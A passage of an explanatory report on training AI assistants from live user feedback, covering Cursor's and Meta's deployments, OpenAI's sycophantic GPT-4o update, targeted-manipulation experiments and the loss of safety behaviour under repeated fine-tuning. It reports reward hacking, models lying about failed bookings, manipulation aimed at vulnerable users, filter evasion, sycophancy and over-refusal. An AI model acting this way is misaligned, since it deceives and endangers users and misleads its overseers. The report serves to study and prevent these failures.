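Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live training but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done, so each hack acts as a bug report. This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice but weaker for a security hole in working code, which might stay in the codebase for years and count as a success the whole time. Even the questions were noticed because somebody was tracking the edit rate, which was not part of the reward.

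#### The live results

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures itself, without confidence intervals, starting rates, sample sizes or the length of the test.

Chance is probably not the main concern with Composer's 3.13% relative fall. At Google, about 7% of turns with a coding assistant drew a negative reaction. If Composer's rate was similar, it fell from 7% to about 6.8%. Detecting that reliably would take a little over 200,000 independent turns in each group, which is feasible for a product of Cursor's size.

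The improvement is hard to interpret because the share of edits that persist can rise when the model attempts fewer hard edits. Suppose Composer edits code for 100 requests, 70 easy and 30 hard, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. If the model instead answers half of the hard requests with a question, it makes 85 edits and about 83% of them persist. That is a relative improvement of 6%, but users have about 70 lasting edits instead of 78. The fall in dissatisfied messages makes it less likely that Composer improved this way, but doesn't rule it out, because people may answer a needless question without complaining. Cursor should therefore publish the number of edits per request alongside the share that persist.

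#### What Cursor has reported since

Later accounts concentrate on simulated training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Engineers added some of these rewards and penalties during training as problems appeared. At one stage the model wrote long chains of reasoning into code comments, and at another it used only its terminal tool.

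Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* addresses the difficulty of finding one mistake among hundreds of actions. If the model calls a tool that does not exist and then recovers, the final reward hardly changes. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records the model's probabilities with the hint. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This is much like the earlier method that compares an answer's probability with and without a user's objection, except that Cursor writes the hint.

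The same account reports more elaborate reward hacks on synthetic tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but instead recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. Neither account gives new A/B results from live use, and Cursor has since twice replaced the model behind the March 2026 figures. SpaceX acquired Cursor in 2026, and The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* describes a model trained from scratch instead of on an open-source base. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* that the two companies were close to launching it.

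### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta's CharacterFlywheel project began in January 2024 and had produced 15 versions by April 2025. Meta used the first seven for development before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight to users.

The two main measures are breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engaged with a character. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight deployed versions raised both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%.

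Depth (average time per user) can mislead without breadth (the number of users) because it leaves out people who stop using the product. If 50 people chat for 20 minutes and 50 for 4 minutes, the average is 12 minutes. If half of the light users then leave, the average rises to 14.7 minutes, although total use falls from 1,200 to 1,100 minutes.

Meta published confidence intervals for these tests, which makes the results stronger evidence than Cursor's. But the tests do not isolate the effect of learning from users, because some versions also added features. In version 9, letting characters generate images on request accounted for a 1.7% gain in breadth. Nie and colleagues also say that model updates do not explain all of the product's growth over the period.

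#### Version 12 and over-optimisation

Before each release, the team measures how often its reward models score the new version's reply higher than the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12, the failure described earlier, won 70.7% on user traffic and 43.7% on internal traffic. Its depth fell by 2.9% and its breadth hardly changed (+0.05%).

This is reward-model over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which training keeps raising the predicted rating after the real one has stopped improving. Suppose each reply's score is its true quality plus a random error that varies as much as quality does. If training picks the highest-scoring of 100 replies, about half of that reply's apparent advantage is error. Its true quality is still well above average, so selection helps at first. Quality declines when training moves to kinds of reply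 that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the model's errors are larger and no longer random. Nie and colleagues believe this happened to version 12 after it fitted too closely to the user traffic behind its reward model.

Emoji use also jumped in versions 11 and 12. The team hid emojis from the reward model, but the average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps. The model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation, so the prompts needed cleaning.

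The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It aims for a win rate of about 60% and sets a ceiling of 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within that ceiling, and engagement recovered. Given one clear failure among eight releases, 65% is a sensible limit for Meta, but another company would have to find its own.

Like a moving reference, the ceiling compares each version only with the one before, so it doesn't limit the total change over many updates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Meta uses for its reward scores, a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. After eight such steps, the odds against the starting version would be about 26 to 1, or a 96% win rate. This assumes that one unchanged reward model judges every step, which is not how Meta works, but it shows how much optimisation the ceiling can allow.

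#### Reward models age too

The reward model must be replaced regularly. Meta's reward model of 23 September 2024 matched annotators' preferences on 72.5% of comparisons from its own batch of fixed conversations, but on only 57.2% from the batch of 18 October. On conversations that annotators held with the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Adding the October data raised accuracy on that batch to 72.1% for fixed conversations and 64.4% for annotators' own. A team that trained a new chat model against a reward model less than a month old could therefore have been optimising a score with almost no relation to annotators' preferences.

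*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model during training. Every few hundred steps, an expensive expert model grades new outputs from the latest checkpoint, and the reward model learns from those grades. Reasonable changes to the interval made little difference. More frequent updates do not correct the expert model's own mistakes.

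#### Safety and wellbeing

Meta applies safety classifiers when users create characters, during conversations, and when selecting training data. A new model reaches users only after passing automated tests and red-teaming. The paper's results give little information about how well these release controls work.

The paper reports that false refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests, fell from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic but were still around 20% on internal traffic in version 15. It also reports that preachy replies became less common and that violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. A violation means that the character broke its assigned role, so a character told to be cruel could be cruel without committing one. The paper gives no rate of harmful replies, so it is unclear whether false refusals fell because the model's judgement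 improved or because it became more willing to comply in general.

The tests also do not measure user wellbeing, although Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connection and wellbeing. The results do not show whether users felt less lonely, slept worse or saw their friends less often.

### What each reward leaves unguarded

Composer's reward is closer to its purpose. A programmer wants working code, and an edit she keeps is fair evidence that she got it. Continuing the conversation after the bug is fixed also earns no more reward.

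A task-outcome reward protects only the user, and only against faults the user notices. If someone asks for software that secretly records a partner's keystrokes and the code works, they will keep it and not complain. The reward therefore needs separate checks for harm to other people and for faults that appear late, such as security scans and bug reports linked to the original edit.

An engagement reward keeps rising the longer a user stays, whether or not the conversation helps her. A woman might talk to an AI character about a quarrel with her sister. If the conversation helps her decide to phone her sister, she may close the app for the evening. If it leaves her more upset and she stays until two in the morning, measured engagement is higher, and so is the reward. The reward can also favour flattery when flattery keeps people talking.

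Average engagement can hide harm to heavy users. If engagement is measured in minutes, one person who chats for five hours counts as much as thirty people who chat for ten minutes each, so a change that makes a few people dependent can look like a modest improvement for everyone. An operator that uses engagement as a reward should cap how much any one person can contribute to it, and set guardrail metrics (measures that must not worsen beyond a fixed limit) for heavy and late-night use.

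### Other systems that learn from conversations

A medication assistant with thousands of daily users contrasts with Composer because its job is to ask questions. It has to learn enough about a person's symptoms to recommend an over-the-counter medicine. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes how the assistant's developers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on logs of past conversations and compared it with the previous model in a four-week live A/B test. The new model gathered complete information in 93% of cases, and 88% of its questions counted as good. Both figures cover only the interview, so a separate check would be needed to establish whether the recommended medicine was safe and whether it helped.

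Its developers periodically pick out ambiguous or poorly handled cases from the live service, so it adapts to live use much more slowly than Cursor's system does. Training on logs avoids exposing patients to a constantly changing model, but the data is partly off-policy.

Most open research has not yet repeatedly retrained an assistant on real users' conversations with its latest version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations, using people's longer chat histories as well as their comments on individual answers. The dataset was fixed, and the paper leaves continual updating of a deployed model for future work.

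*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a training loop for when the company cannot access a user's computer or compute a numerical reward. The method extracts general lessons from text produced during the deployed model's interactions, such as error messages and descriptions of results. It then trains those lessons into the weights and redeploys the improved model to collect better experience. Dropping the reward model removes one target for over-optimisation, but the method can still train a wrong lesson into the weights.

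RLinf's reproduction of Tab connects an open-source code editor plugin to a training system. The plugin reports a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within 10 seconds. The published experiment didn't have enough users, so it used a language model to score each completion from 0 to 10 instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9, passing a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, which scored 6.5. The same judge model supplied the training signal and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's scoring rather than from writing better code. RLinf recommends trying live updates first on users who have opted in, and releasing a model more widely only if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate.

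*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tested two rounds of training, the first on existing logs and the second on the model's own interactions. In the second round, the updated model attempted new tasks and was trained on a simulated user's reactions. Every method compared produced gains in both rounds. Two rounds are too few to show whether the gains last, since Kongsilp's self-judging models also improved at first and then declined.

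## Testing for flattery and manipulation when approval is the reward

Training an assistant on thumbs-ups makes well-liked replies more common, whatever people liked about them. People usually like a reply because it is useful, but a worse reply can earn a higher reward if it is more pleasant to read. Someone with a weak business plan may prefer to hear that it is brilliant, and someone who asked the assistant to book a flight will be happier with a false confirmation than with an error message.

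### How an average can favour harming a few people

An operator that trains on approval is maximising:

average approval = Σ (group's share of users × group's approval rate for the replies it receives)

The formula has no term for harm, and it allows the assistant to give different groups different replies. Suppose 1,000 people who have given up alcohol ask whether one drink would hurt. 980 of them approve of a cautious answer 80% of the time and an encouraging one 30% of the time. The other 20 approve of a cautious answer 40% of the time and an encouraging one 90% of the time.

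| Policy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution for everyone | 784 | 8 | 79.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 294 | 18 | 31.2% |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | 784 | 18 | 80.2% |

The policy that encourages only the 20 to drink scores highest. In an A/B test it would look like a small improvement.

The model does not have to identify those people perfectly. With these rates, encouraging someone in the smaller group gains 0.5 approvals on average and encouraging anyone else loses 0.5, so encouragement raises expected approval whenever the conversation suggests that the user is more likely than not to be in the smaller group. If that group were ten times rarer, average approval would rise by less, but encouragement would still be the highest-scoring reply to anyone who clearly belonged to it.

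### The GPT‑4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

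Reward changes that look harmless individually can together favor flattery. Suppose the primary reward gives a plain answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a signal based on users' reactions gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the new signal has a quarter of the total weight, the plain answer still scores higher, 0.75 to 0.675. If a second signal with the same scores also gets a quarter, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or a test of the update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the problem.

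The update went through the usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users seeking dangerous help.

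OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic".

OpenAI chose to release the model even though testers were uneasy about it; its metrics were good. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began the rollback on Monday.

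OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, try some updates first with volunteers, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. In its earlier post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also planned to let users choose between several default personalities, which would help people who dislike flattery but could also let those most drawn to constant agreement choose more of it.

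### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy in conversations that resemble real use and making that score part of the reward in training, to reduce sycophancy. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, the latest GPT‑4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT‑5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT‑4o with free users and 75% less often with paid users.

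A model trained on a sycophancy score may improve that score partly by learning the grader's quirks, so the results from live traffic are more persuasive. But OpenAI called those results preliminary and gave no starting rate. User reactions also still shape the product through GPT‑5's router, which chooses the model that answers each request. The router is trained continuously on signals that include users' preferences and their decisions to switch models.

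In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that the company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. The addendum also introduced a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT‑5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. The test uses deliberately difficult cases, so it does not measure how often the problem occurs.

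OpenAI has since retired GPT‑4o, and at least 13 lawsuits allege that the model caused harm, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026. OpenAI says its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. A per-response rate can make a long conversation look safer than it is. At 99%, a conversation with 50 responses would have about a 40% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent.

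### The Williams and Carroll experiments

The GPT‑4o update made the model flatter people generally. A model that targets harmful behavior at the users who respond well to it would be harder to notice. Months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on approval can produce such a model.

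They started with Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies on the users' behalf, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas many methods need a preference between two replies. The team ran this training in four settings.

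| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful the user already wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | News of a successful booking, when the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the harmful option | To leave out the risks, so that more users chose it |
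| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Several Gemma‑2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed similar changes.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies. The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by giving most users better judgement and adding hints about each user's character to the background text. When only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while answering everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares of such users, and it occurred even when the text did not describe anyone as gullible.

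Manipulation tailored to one person is a particular danger of learning from users. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so a trick has to work on annotators in general. But when a user has just described her life, the model can use those details to tailor the trick to her.

#### Safety training and filters

The team mixed ordinary safety examples into each training round. Even at 75% of the training data, these examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the remaining harm harder to detect.

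Filtering worked better, but not reliably. A stronger model, GPT‑4o mini, removed harmful conversations before training. The team tried four versions of the filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that scored harm from 1 to 5, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model being trained from lying about failed bookings. That model instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

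Training on approval often left scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark unchanged, so these standard tests were a poor way to detect the harm. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the therapy model scored no differently from the original model. Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either, because it nearly always described the harmful reply as good for the user.

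The researchers built the users' approval of harm into the simulation, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would approve. They also describe the risky-action setting as unrealistic. But the 2% result means that the argument holds even if only a small minority of users would approve, and a product with hundreds of millions of users very likely has some who would.

### Whether real users correct the fault

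Composer's reward hacks gave some support to Cursor's view that users' complaints expose cheating. But a user can penalize a bad reply only if she can see its outcome before she reacts, and she has a reason to do so only if she is the one harmed.

Code that fails to run meets both conditions. The false flight confirmation fails the first, since the traveller may give a thumbs-up on Monday and discover the problem at the airport on Friday. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that 20% of ratings for an honest error message are thumbs-up, compared with 90% for a false confirmation. The error message then averages −0.6 and the false confirmation 0.8. If the operator subtracts 2 for each missed flight it traces to the original conversation, it has to trace more than 70% of them before the false confirmation scores lower than the error message.

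Encouraging a user to drink is a different case. The user can see exactly what the assistant said and wanted to hear it at the time, but the harm comes later.

#### What people reward in experiments

Later studies have tested parts of this argument on real people without training a model on their reactions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned manipulation or deception. Sycophantic replies also increased users' trust in the model. This suggests that training on users' positive feedback would make models more sycophantic.

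A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 participants to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each participant said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. A version told to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely to do so, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. Weaker evidence suggested that they were also less willing to use it again.

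The ordinary chatbot's advice also moved people an average of 0.22 standard deviations away from their initial leanings, and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Its bias towards the user mattered less than the information it provided. This is good evidence that a sycophantic assistant doesn't always distort its users' decisions. But participants knew what the decision was about and had incentives to choose well, conditions that make bad advice easier to notice.

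*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) helps reconcile the two results. About 400 people discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of four versions of GPT‑5.4 mini. One version put accuracy first, one had no special instructions (the default), and two were mildly or strongly sycophantic. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. Each version had only about 50 participants per study, so the studies could have missed a modest difference.

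These two experiments suggest that approval penalises frank disagreement more reliably than it rewards extra flattery. Training on the average user's approval might therefore keep a model about as sycophantic as it is now rather than make it more so. That level is already high, though, and these averages don't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

Users who object to flattery may also stop contributing ratings. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people stop conversing with an assistant once they notice the flattery and use it only for practical tasks. One user describes coming to accept the flattery out of loneliness. If users who object leave and those who tolerate flattery stay, a growing share of later ratings will come from the users who stay.

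The evidence from the GPT‑4o incident is also mixed. Users in the A/B test approved of the update, so their ratings did not expose the fault. Feedback after the full release helped OpenAI recognise the fault within days, but only because staff looked at what users said as well as at the score.

### How current models score

Removing thumbs ratings from the reward would not remove sycophancy. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 training checkpoints from 30 open models and found that most already gave in to users before any preference training. Preference training then raised the average in some cases and lowered it in others. Other kinds of training can add to the problem. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary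 questions and by 11.0 when the user also stated a belief.

Recent results vary with the model and the test.

| Model | Published | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.4 mini | November 2026 | Agreement with the user's stated view on language research | 71.7% by default, 54.8% when told to put accuracy first |
| GPT‑5.4 mini | November 2026 | Accuracy on factual questions when the user keeps objecting | 59.6% by default, 81.9% when told to put accuracy first |
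| GPT‑4o, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro | April 2026 | Replies after a long conversation containing delusional beliefs | High risk and low safety |
| GPT‑5.2 | April 2026 | Safety in the same kind of conversation | Substantially better than GPT‑4o |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | October 2026 | Reinforcement of possible delusions and unhealthy dependence | Less likely than before |

The first two rows come from Naveed and Fain, and the third comes from *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), which used human raters. Digital Trends reported the last two and attributed the Sol result to Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards greater sycophancy.

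The instruction to put accuracy first made a large difference in Naveed and Fain's tests, and it takes little effort to try. It also lowered user ratings, so an operator that judges versions by approval might remove it.

### A test plan for each update

Because sycophancy has several sources, the operator should compare each new version with the current one and with a fixed earlier checkpoint. Both comparisons should use the system prompt, memory and interface that users get.

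#### Paired prompts

A tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit because of a scuffed wall. In one prompt she is sure he can, in another she is sure he can't, and in a third she gives no opinion. The facts and the law are the same, so the assistant should reach the same conclusion each time. The test includes both opinions because an assistant that agrees with one of them may have reached the same conclusion without it.

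*SyPS* (2026) extends this to eight versions of each situation. One is neutral, and another includes an instruction to judge independently. In the other six, the user sounds confident, sounds hesitant, seeks validation, claims that others agree, expresses distress or presents the opposite view. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also asks each question as a casual chat, a neutral request and a request for an expert's assessment, since a model may resist pressure in only one of these styles.

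Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so Huang and Cai compare the effect of an objection such as "Are you sure?" with that of a neutral remark. After the neutral remark alone, one early OLMo‑3 checkpoint abandoned its previous answer with an average probability of 46%. A tester who used only objections would have mistaken this instability for sycophancy.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the current version changes its answer 14% of the time after an objection and 6% of the time after a neutral remark, a difference of 8 points. The new version changes its answer 19% and 7% of the time, a difference of 12 points. Sycophancy appears to have risen by 4 points, but the margin of error is also about 4 points if the results are independent. A smaller test would probably miss an increase of this size.

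The operator should keep the result for every question, because two models with similar averages can give in to users' objections on different questions. For Tülu‑3 70B, results from the preceding training stage's checkpoint identified the released model's weakest questions with 90% precision, compared with 50% for results from a model trained differently from the same base. A sensible test set therefore combines the questions on which the last version did worst with new ones chosen at random. It should also include cases where the user objects with good evidence, or the developers may produce an assistant that never admits a mistake.

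#### Results by vulnerability

Paired prompts can also vary the user's background while keeping the request the same. For example, two users might ask the same question about a drink, where one has supportive friends and makes her own decisions, and the other says the assistant is the only one who understands her. Because the users are invented, testers don't need to build psychological profiles of real customers.

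Testers need to report results separately for each group of users. Suppose an update leaves the rate of harmful replies at 0.5% for most users but raises it from 1% to 40% for the 2% who are vulnerable. The overall rate rises from about 0.5% to 1.3%. In a random sample of 500 conversations, testers would expect about three harmful replies before the update and six after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they run 200 conversations with vulnerable users, they can expect 2 harmful replies before the update and 80 after.

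The invented users may lack the cue that the model has learned to respond to. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, where the learned behaviour is most likely to appear. Reviewers could start with conversations in which the new version's reply differs most from the old version's and earns a much higher reward. Some tests should also use long conversation histories, because delusions and dependence develop over many messages.

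#### Outcomes that arrive later

An operator can check whether approval lasts by asking a random sample of users again later. Suppose a new version raises same-day approval from 79% to 80%. Four weeks later, 2,000 users of each version are asked whether they are still glad they got the advice. If 70% say yes for the old version and 66% for the new one, the new version has served people worse despite its higher same-day approval, since the 4-point drop is larger than the margin of error of about 3 points.

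Only about 40 of those 2,000 people would belong to the vulnerable 2%, so the operator would need to recruit more of them, with their consent, to study that group. Someone who has come to depend on an assistant may also stay satisfied with it for months, so where possible the operator should check a fact that the assistant can't change by persuading the user, such as whether the airline has a record of the booking.

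## Keeping safety behaviour intact through repeated updates

An assistant can become less safe even when its training never rewards harm. Suppose engineers retrain it on 5,000 good answers about spreadsheets, recipes and homework. The new version is better at all three, but it may also be more willing to explain how to break into a neighbour's house. Researchers have reported this effect since 2023, and it has many chances to occur in a system that is retrained every few hours.

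### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Refusals share weights with the model's other behaviour, and a toy model shows how this makes them vulnerable. The toy model refuses any request that scores above zero. A dangerous subject adds 2 to the score, and a request for step-by-step instructions subtracts 1, because most such requests are harmless. A request for bomb-making instructions therefore scores 1, and the toy model refuses it.

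Engineers then train the model on thousands of harmless how-to questions with helpful answers. This training makes answering more likely by increasing the amount subtracted for instructions, say from 1 to 2.5. The bomb request now scores −0.5, so the model answers it. This is catastrophic forgetting of a safety behaviour, although none of the new examples mentioned a bomb.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed a similar drift in real models. They trained a model on harmful answers and recorded the direction its weights moved. When they trained the original model on ordinary instructions, its weights also drifted steadily in that direction. With Qwen3‑8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest part of the drift. It then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed, so an operator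 who tested the model only early on would have seen little cause for concern.

Safety training also tends to teach a very narrow response. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama‑3‑8B‑Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among replies to harmless requests appeared about 1% of the time. They then trained a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, irrelevant sentence. The model learned each response within about 100 training steps, which suggests that it had linked a stock phrase to harmful requests without learning much about the harm.

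Zhang and colleagues call a fixed refusal an outlier because it is far from the model's usual way of writing, which they think makes it easy for later training to overwrite. Their measurements support this explanation but do not prove it, because the fixed refusals differed from natural replies in length as well as in style and content, and the experiment did not fully separate these factors.

### How much safety a model loses

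The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. If a judge, normally another model, finds harmful content in 24 of 240 replies, the rate is 10%. Despite the name, many tests use plain requests without trying to trick the model. The rate depends on the requests and the judge, so figures from different studies are not directly comparable.

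In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on new examples) could undo much of its safety training. Between 10 and 100 harmful examples were enough, and fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

How much safety a model loses depends on the new task. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave LLaMA2‑7B, an older Meta model, safety training on 10,000 examples and then trained it on one of three harmless tasks. The attack success rate was 66.0% after training on maths problems, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

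A live system goes through many rounds of updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on code, German summaries and science questions, one task after another, in all six orders. Every order left both models with a higher attack success rate than before training. On average, the rate rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral‑7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama‑3‑8B.

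The order of the datasets made a large difference. Llama's rate was 10.4% after a first round of science questions, but its final rate averaged 47.7% when the science questions came last. A dataset that seems safe in one update may therefore do much more damage after two others. Safety also declined when the type of data stayed the same, as three successive batches of code raised the rate by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

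The same training made Llama much less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a deliberately difficult set of these, its refusal rate fell from 72.4% to about 12%. Users would probably welcome that change, but it came with a large increase in harmful answers. The fall in false refusals in Meta's chat characters could also have come with more harmful answers.

### Replaying safety examples

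The most direct remedy is to keep training on the old behaviour. Engineers store some harmful requests with safe replies, add some harmless borderline requests with helpful replies, and mix both into every round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500 stored examples for every 5,000 new ones.

The model can learn from the stored examples either by reproducing the written replies or by matching the original model's outputs for the same requests. The second method, distillation, compares the two models' logits, the scores that each assigns to possible next tokens. The table gives averages over three task orders, with false refusals measured on the difficult borderline requests.

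| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: false refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Plus written replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Plus original model's outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Plus both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

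Training on written replies made Mistral far safer than it was at the start, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless borderline requests. Training it to match its original outputs largely preserved its original behaviour, including its faults. Matching therefore suits an operator whose deployed model has already passed its safety tests. If the deployed model is unsafe, the operator also needs to train on written replies and check carefully for false refusals.

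The mix of stored examples also matters. In the main experiments, 70% were harmful requests and 30% were harmless. With an equal split, Mistral's false refusals fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

Neither form of replay noticeably reduced what the models learned from the new tasks. For example, Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under every method. An operator who watched only task scores would therefore miss that the models became less safe without replay and refused harmless requests with it.

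Replay can work with few examples. When Alssum and colleagues trained LLaMA2 on maths data that was 10% harmful, replaying 250 stored safety examples with distillation kept the attack success rate at 2.3%, and replaying 50 kept it at 3.5%. The stored set still needs regular additions, because a model trained repeatedly on the same 50 examples may do less well on new kinds of harm.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether an internal measurement could replace these behavioural tests. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. In Mistral, distillation left this direction almost unchanged, yet the model answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Training on written replies rotated the direction much further but produced the safest model, so ranking the two models by how little the direction changed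 would have put the less safe one first.

### Restricting which weights can change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to protect the weights that matter most for safety. It minimises:

loss on new task + Σ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight's current value and θᵢˢᵃᶠᵉ is its value in the safe model. Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much changing that weight affects the model's performance on safety examples. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

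Suppose λ is 1, and two weights have importance values of 100 and 1. Moving each by 0.2 adds a penalty of 2.0 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Training will therefore change the second weight rather than the first, unless changing the first greatly reduces the task loss.

Problems arise when the same weights matter for both safety and the new task. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, EWC protected safety poorly during maths training, after which attacks still succeeded 44.8% of the time. It protected safety better during programming training, but the model then solved only 8.5% of the test problems, compared with 20.7% without EWC.

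A second approach restricts the gradient, the direction of weight change that would increase a loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. A‑GEM, short for averaged gradient episodic memory, compares the gradient for the new task with the gradient for stored safety examples. If their dot product is negative, reducing the task loss would increase the safety loss, so A‑GEM removes the conflicting part:

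new gradient = g_task − (g_task · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) × g_safe

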